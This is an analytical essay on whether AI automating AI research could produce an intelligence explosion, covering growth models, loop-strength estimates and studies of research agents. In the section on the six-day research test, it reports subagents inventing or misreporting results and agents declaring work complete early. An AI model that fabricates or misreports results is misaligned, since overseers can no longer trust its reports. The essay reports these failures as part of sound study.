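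Even a very efficient learner would need some experience of each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. The bigger uncertainty is whether employers would allow it, because their data often protects them from competitors. An AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a version that only the owner may use. Forethought admits that employers might distrust such a deal and that staff might resist, but thinks competition would eventually push the holdouts to agree. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

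Forethought and Reed both think AI will need data from real workplaces, but they disagree about whether getting it would take months or years. The difference matters a great deal for how soon AI could transform the economy. An intelligence explosion inside AI companies doesn't have to wait for that data, because AI that is bad at running restaurants can still improve training algorithms.

### Data on AI research itself

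The data objection matters for an intelligence explosion only if AI lacks the data it needs to learn AI research, which Forethought thinks is plausible. Programming data is abundant, but there are far fewer records of how good researchers choose between ideas. If practice at one research task continues to help little with others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of a very varied job. Forethought concedes that this might significantly delay the automation of AI research. The companies already employ the people whose skills they want to copy, but an important research decision may take months to prove right or wrong, so even a large company collects examples slowly.

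AI could also match human researchers and later fall behind them again. Forethought expects that when AI first does as much for AI progress as human researchers do, it will still learn much less efficiently than people and will make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes from the tutorials, discussions, working code and other material that people have written about present methods. When AI invents an important new technique, no such material will exist for it. A few papers about the technique would not teach AI as thoroughly, so its research ability could drop below human level. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing material itself, but that would take time and computing power.

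Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion would still happen, mainly because data problems would slow each round of AI improvement by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive rounds would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. The argument depends on the percentage slowdown staying about the same from round to round. If each new technique were further from anything people had written about, and the rounds took 50%, 125% and 238% longer, every round would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

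## When AI progress would keep speeding itself up

Forethought's answer to the paradigm tax works only if each round of AI improvement would otherwise be shorter than the one before. Rounds get shorter if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have built a simple model of these two rates. Most versions assume AI can already do every research task, which leaves out uneven abilities, but some newer ones let AI do only part of the work.

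### The basic model

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities. One is the efficiency of AI software, A. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The other is research effort, R, such as the number of researchers. The model gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

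The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, for example, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Ord shows what changes when AI does all of it. The amount of research is then the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so R = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

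growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the company buys no more chips, C stays the same. Better software then raises the growth rate by supplying more AI researchers, but also lowers it by using up the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If doubling research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

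The table shows one run of the model just above the threshold, one exactly on it and one just below. In each run, λ is 1, the number of chips is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Returns (r) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
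| 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

All three runs end with software about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, so software still improves below the threshold. Over the first two or three doublings, the runs would be hard to tell apart.

In the top run, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about four and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Software efficiency may have an upper limit, and each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because a company has to train and test a new model before it can help with research. By the twentieth doubling in the top run, a round would last about three weeks. Ord shows that efficiency can't reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

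Progress could still be faster than exponential without that. If software doubled once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on, it would never reach infinity, but it would soon look like an explosion.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how generation time, the time an improvement takes to come back as faster research, limits the speed of AI self-improvement. Burtsev borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. When the number is above 1, a small extra improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next round, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. If the number is 1.2 and the generation time is six months, the effect of the extra improvement can double no faster than about once every 1.9 years, however many researchers the company has.

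### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assesses whether software alone could sustain the loop on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that can replace any researcher who works remotely for a leading AI company. The company could run far more of these systems than it has human researchers, so the pace of progress would jump as soon as they existed. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on r.

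They estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. They measure software efficiency by the computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Efficiency doubled about every 15 months for running image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2017, and every four to six months for training translation systems.

The training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, and the amount of text a model could process per dollar doubled every 3.6 months. Forethought considers eight months too slow because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and 3.6 months too fast because it partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about six months.

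Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at leading AI companies at about 2.3-fold a year, which means a doubling every ten months or so. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort every ten, r is about 1.7. Forethought's own range is 1 to 4. Tadepalli sets it beside other published estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1–4 |
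| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1, so past progress does not settle whether the loop would sustain itself. Most of the central values are slightly above 1. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports a more pessimistic estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

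These estimates may also be too high for a company with a fixed number of chips, because AI companies made their past software gains while their computing power was growing rapidly. Tadepalli describes a study that retrained older model designs with and without certain innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations that helped equally at any scale, and the rest depended on training larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until the company has enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and have to wait years for the chips to use them.

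### Whether experiments would hold research back

Research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers. Automating the researchers multiplies only one of the two, so the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, the σ of the constant-elasticity function. Whitfill and Wu work out what the threshold becomes in each case:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as before: λ must be larger than β.
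- If σ is exactly 1, λ must be larger by enough to make up for the fixed experiments. If computing power has half the weight in research, λ has to be more than twice β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas have to get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion. So whether a software-only explosion is plausible depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

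Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from companies' past spending on researchers and computing power. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing power will buy much more of it per researcher. If the relative price of researchers rises by 1% and computing power per researcher rises by 2%, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on headcount, pay, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

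The simpler version counts all research computing power alike and gives σ = 2.58, which means computing power and labour replace each other easily. The other version counts experiments near the size of the leading models and gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite results because one uses the price of a unit of computing power and the other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the leading models. The price of a unit of computing power fell sharply compared with pay, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, which suggests that they were replacing labour with cheaper computing power. But the leading models grew so much that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than pay. Companies still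 spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. This matters most for the version that counts large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

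Forethought expects companies to find ways around a shortage of experiments, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the chip-hours needed for an experiment of a given quality. But if a company uses the same gains to train a more capable leading model, experiments near that model's level take as many chip-hours as before. Whitfill and Wu's version with large experiments therefore assumes that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can run. The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn enough from experiments much smaller than the models they want to improve.

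Whitfill and Wu suggest that labour can replace computing power when researchers choose experiments more carefully or design them so that a small test is enough. Doing either well takes research taste, one of AI's more persistent weaknesses. All their data come from years when people did nearly all the thinking, so even a correct estimate of σ for human researchers could be too high for AI researchers that run experiments quickly but choose them badly.

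### When AI can do only some of the research

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model also implies that running more copies of an AI would overcome any weakness the copies share.

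Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so doing more of some tasks only partly makes up for doing too little of others.

This gives a formula for the most research that can be done with unlimited AI labour:

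maximum research effort = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity between tasks. When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main estimate sets σ to 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model. This allows far larger gains than a σ of 0. The table shows the maximum as a multiple of what the researchers could do without AI.

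| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

The formula assumes that people freed from 90% of the work can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. If those tasks require judgement, which extra time may do little to improve, the figures for 0.61 are probably too high.

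For an intelligence explosion, each doubling of total research effort must more than double both AI's efficiency and the maximum in the formula. If σ is 0.61, the maximum doubles whenever the share of tasks that only people can do falls by about 24%.

AI progress would keep accelerating even if people always did some of the work, as long as their share of tasks kept shrinking fast enough. For example, AI might go from doing 90% of tasks to 93%, 95% and then 96%. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reaches a similar conclusion about the whole economy, where automating new tasks fast enough can make up for the slowdown from tasks that only people can do.

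If AI could never do a certain 5% of research tasks, the maximum research effort would stop rising and an explosion in the strict sense would be impossible. But progress could still speed up dramatically for a few years before reaching that limit, which is 20 times the original research effort if σ is 0 and more than 2,000 times if σ is 0.61.

Better capability alone would not keep AI progress speeding up either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work. It has no more AI labour than before, so progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

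Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency 1.07 times and maximum capability 3.45 times. An explosion requires both figures to exceed 1, and the one for efficiency barely does. In simulations that account for uncertainty in the data, only efficiency falls short in 37% of cases, only capability in 7%, and both in another 7%.

This suggests that gaps in what AI can do are rarely the obstacle. But the estimate for capability relies on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the research work people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power.

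Ranking all tasks by length removes most of the unevenness that the delay argument is about. An AI that can do a four-hour programming task is treated as if it could also make a four-hour judgement about which project to fund. Most of METR's tasks are easier to check than such a judgement. If AI improves more slowly on the tasks that hold research back, the figure of 3.45 is too high.

The true value would have to be far below this estimate to prevent an explosion. The estimate is proportional to how fast the time horizon grows, so it would fall to 1 if the horizon doubled about every 15 months instead of every four. AI's horizon on hard-to-check research tasks might be growing that slowly, but nobody has measured it. If it doubled once a year, the capability condition would still barely hold.

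Even if both conditions hold, Tadepalli's figure for efficiency implies very little acceleration at first. With r at 1.07, λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about 49 months, compared with 60 months at a constant pace. A year's delay from another cause would cancel that gain of about 11 months.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would stop an explosion. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as simply more efficient at that task, so it may understate how much a sudden improvement in AI's research taste would speed up progress.

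Burtsev instead treats a weak task as a loss somewhere in the development process. The reproduction number is the potential gain from better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that reaches the next model, divided by how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times the rate at which research gets harder. The reproduction number is then 0.9 if 60% of the gain gets through, so improvements fade, and 1.2 if 80% does, so they build on one another. An AI that proposed many excellent changes but couldn't tell which ones to keep might lose enough of the gain for improvements to fade. Human reviewers could recover some of that loss if they could keep up with the proposals.

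### Acceleration in only some skills

In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in so many ways. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for roughly what Tadepalli calls an intelligence explosion, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which AI's capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

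One way to model the loop is to break it into three links and multiply their strengths. The links are how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's capabilities, and how much better capabilities add to research effort. Each strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee sustained acceleration, because the links may weaken as ideas get harder to find or as chips, data or people run short.

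The feedback loop in AI progress requires only the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities alone are more likely to accelerate in the near term than all capabilities together, and that the acceleration would probably show up in software, mathematics, games and other work that is easy to check.

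Such an acceleration would make AI more uneven. An economist who watched only productivity figures might see little sign of an intelligence explosion while AI companies were already in the middle of one. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept helping with ordinary work as much as before, and Reed's data objection is a reason to expect that they wouldn't.

AI may also be good at improving only some kinds of algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If each uses half the computing power, Amdahl's law limits the gain for the whole system to a factor of 2. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can get at most twice as fast.

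The result could be what they call a growth spurt. AI progress would accelerate for a while, perhaps meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, then slow once the easily improved parts were nearly perfect. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new kinds of model.

One spurt of progress could start another if it produced something more generally useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. That would remove two of AI's most persistent weaknesses. The delay would then last only until a narrow research system found such an algorithm.

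### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength of the three links, measuring capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the link from research to algorithms has a strength of about 1, meaning that doubling research effort about doubles algorithmic efficiency. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's index score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to about double research effort. Each point, such as the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to add about 15%.

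Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the loop a little under 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be for AI progress to keep speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the loop is probably weaker than that.

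The futurist Ramez Naam, in a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale. Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's figures about its own research. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. By contrast, on METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people three hours.

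Naam notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's token use per researcher also rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the tokens were the only cause of the extra experiments, doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. Naam adds that training models for longer and letting them think for longer both bring steeply diminishing returns.

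The number of experiments probably leaves out some of AI's contribution to research. It doesn't reflect better choices of experiment, and a shortage of chips may have kept it low even if AI was very useful. The engineers' estimate of their own productivity, on the other hand, is probably too high. The estimates of loop strength depend heavily on what one counts. If research effort had grown 1.6-fold instead of fourfold over the same 16 index points, Cunningham and colleagues' method would give a loop strength of about 0.19, which is within Naam's range.

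Forethought and Tadepalli get figures around or above 1 mainly because they estimate only how much software improves when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues use almost the same figure for that effect, but they multiply it by how much a better model adds to research effort today. Current AI still needs people for essential parts of the work, so a better model adds less than it would if AI could do everything. Uneven ability is therefore a large part of why the loop is weak now, and the loop could become much stronger when AI learns the remaining tasks.

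Naam doubts that it would become strong enough even then, because extra AI researchers working in parallel may add little, which corresponds to a low λ in the basic model. In Forethought's example, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume an even larger effect, with software improving 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents helped finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrank quickly and sometimes stopped.

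OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, seems to be evidence on the other side. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the extra ones contributed, which someone would have to measure. Naam's experiments, though, add copies of a fixed model, whereas in the loop each new model would be better as well as cheaper to run. The experiments are therefore better evidence against an explosion that relies only on more copies than against one in which the models also improve.

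The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic has recently been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to a METR study described in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). But Burtsev shows that fast progress is a poor test of whether the loop sustains itself, because more chips and staff can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback. The loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration.

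Estimates for a single company may miss some of the feedback, since companies copy one another's ideas, hire one another's staff and use the same tools. In Burtsev's model, improvements can build on one another across an industry even when they would fade within any one company. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone and pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.4, their combined number is 1.1. A company that is weak at one part of research could benefit in this way from a rival that is good at it.

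Revenue can also make up for a weak software loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys chips and data that improve AI further. When Cunningham and colleagues include these effects, the strengths of the separate loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the revenue loops together have to contribute more than 0.4 for AI progress to keep speeding itself up. Progress that relied on revenue would be slower, because companies have to build data centres. According to World Commerce Review's column, an economic explosion could take many decades to arrive if the combined feedback is only just above the threshold.

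## How well AI does the separate tasks of AI research

Whether premise 3 of the delay argument holds for AI research depends on which parts of the work AI can't yet do alone. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this. They mostly cover software engineering and largely leave out coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

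The software benchmarks have little left to measure. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 455* that most people Clark meets at leading AI companies now write their code entirely through AI, and increasingly have it write the tests too. Clark concludes that AI is good enough to automate a major component of AI research. Evidence from inside AI companies is more mixed, even for engineering.

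### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in 2026, in September and November. The September report used a random 2% of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose over those months, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

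The November report, which uses an updated method, gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. OpenAI estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Results differ greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from the November report, taken from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

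| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing the code that runs a model for millions of users. Even so, the lowest figure is, surprisingly, for writing code, which is supposed to be AI's strength. The code that runs finished models has to work with a company's own systems and chips, which public benchmarks don't include.

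The weakest results in the table are probably not the most important for premise 3. A program can test whether code for running a model works and how fast it is, so companies can train AI to write it better. The table has no results for choosing what to work on. In September, OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. That could mean researchers do the planning themselves, or only that a plan takes fewer words than a program.

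Agents have already removed one bottleneck for researchers, which was getting help when an experiment stopped working. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to give this help, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has ended its sessions.

### How far to trust the percentages

Researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, and they may decide differently as the agents improve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the figures therefore don't isolate changes in capability. If researchers handed over only well-defined three-hour coding jobs in March but had added vague ones by October, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped giving them the others, which would make the rise overstate the improvement.

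Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also distort the success rate. Suppose the November figures excluded them too, and that they made up a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37%, if all the uncertain tasks had failed, to 57%, if all had succeeded. It would probably be below the reported 46%, because AI tends to do badly at work that is hard to judge.

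The classifier may also count some failures as successes. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents need close supervision because an assignment that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

An agent that fails at a task on its own can still be very useful to someone who corrects it. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that agents are worth far more to researchers than unassisted success rates imply.

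OpenAI also asked the researchers where the ideas behind recent models came from. Those in post-training, the stage after pretraining, and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, one researcher credited Codex with key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. So AI was contributing more to the ideas by November, but in only one of the areas OpenAI asked about.

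### Two research questions and six days

When an agent completes a four-hour task, a person has still chosen the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

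One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differs from the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, money for computing power, full web access and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

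The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Before the test, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' opening ideas were also good, and both reviewers found them similar to their own early approaches.

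Problems began when early experiments failed. The agent working on data changes considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small, inconclusive experiments. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

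AI reviewers set up by the researchers warned the agents about many of the flaws that human reviewers later criticised, and the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. One outside AI reviewer was much more lenient than the others, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

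They also used their time and money badly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long work takes from human records, and so don't account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents also forgot instructions as the days passed, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

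Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. If anything, the agents dropped exciting claims too readily. Subagents, which do parts of the work for a main agent, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

#### What the test can support

The main weakness of this test is that it covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team disclose that they had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The task was also demanding, since few people could write a paper for a leading conference in six days. But more time would probably not have helped the agents, which left so much of their budget unused. The agents had to submit a paper and could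 not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged weak negative results.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and got the same outcome, with nearly all the same failures. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours of its allotted time unused. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, so little remained for testing the best one properly. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

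The team could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities at leading-edge AI research. Better models have come out since, so the result describes the middle of 2026. It is strong evidence that models could then do the engineering for a research project but not run one, and weaker evidence about how long that will last.

Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much AI companies' progress depends on this kind of open-ended research, so the weakness they found may matter less for an intelligence explosion than it seems.

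### Research with a score to beat

AI does much better when a research task comes with a score. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published a test in which agents tried to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The usual method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

Prime Intellect ran 18 models in 153 attempts lasting several days each, according to Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It cut off the agents' internet access so that they couldn't look up other people's solutions. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the usual method and the human record.

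None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every component that worked resembled a published one. Fable 5 therefore showed that it could find, combine and tune known techniques, which is much of everyday AI research. The test provided no evidence that it could have invented those techniques.

Prime Intellect also found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. So some parts of research judgement improve as models improve, at least where a score soon shows whether a choice was good. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents working on open-ended questions failed at much the same parts of research.

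OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a real project. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the model worked from fairly loose instructions. OpenAI estimated that this saved its researchers several weeks, according to Kirgis and colleagues. That is much longer than the tasks in OpenAI's own success figures. But companies routinely post-train models and have benchmarks for checking the result, so this project was more like Prime Intellect's test than the NeurIPS questions.

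Anthropic made a bolder claim in June, when it said, according to The Decoder, that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. A count of decisions may be misleading, though. In a project with 100 decisions, Claude might make 95, such as which setting to try next, while people make the five that determine whether the project is worth doing. Those five wouldn't get better if Claude made the other 95 twice as fast.

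### Why real tasks look so much shorter than benchmark tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares these company figures with the time horizon. Naam calculates that AI at OpenAI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success. The equivalent figure at Google is about nine minutes, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. On METR's benchmark, Naam estimates 80% horizons of almost nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, 41 times Google's.

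If the gap is that large, forecasts based on benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much AI research AI can do. Several differences between the two kinds of measurement could explain part of the gap.

The benchmark figures are Naam's estimates, based on a rule of thumb that the length of task a model can do at 80% success doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model could actually do only tasks half as long as the rule gives, the gap would be half as large.

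**The two measurements may assume different people.** For its benchmark, METR timed skilled people who knew the field but had no background on the specific task (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). Someone who already knows the code and the project can be much faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's times are for such a person and the full tenfold correction applies, the gaps shrink to 3.3 and 4.1. But OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so the right correction could be anything from none to tenfold.

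**Some real requests can't succeed.** A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may break. If one request in ten fails for such reasons, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as it does in OpenAI's November figures, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to about a third of its length, but would shorten the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests, and finds that uncertainty about the size of the allowance doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

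**Researchers choose which tasks to give agents.** They may skip tasks they expect an agent to fail, which makes agents look better than they are. But because they lose little when an agent fails, they may also type a vague one-line request to see what comes back, which makes agents look worse. The second habit would matter most for short tasks, which determine the 80% horizon.

**Benchmark tasks and OpenAI's real tasks are scored differently.** Benchmark tasks usually have automatic checks, whereas a classifier scores OpenAI's real tasks, and a task doesn't count towards the unassisted rate if a person had to step in. The benchmark's scoring is probably more misleading, because code that passes automatic tests is often not good enough to use.

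The 50% success horizon is a useful check because impossible requests affect it less. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon between two and three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on METR's tests in March, and the models OpenAI was using by October were stronger. The horizon on METR's tests is therefore probably at least four or five times as long as on OpenAI's tasks, unless OpenAI's time estimates assume a much faster worker.

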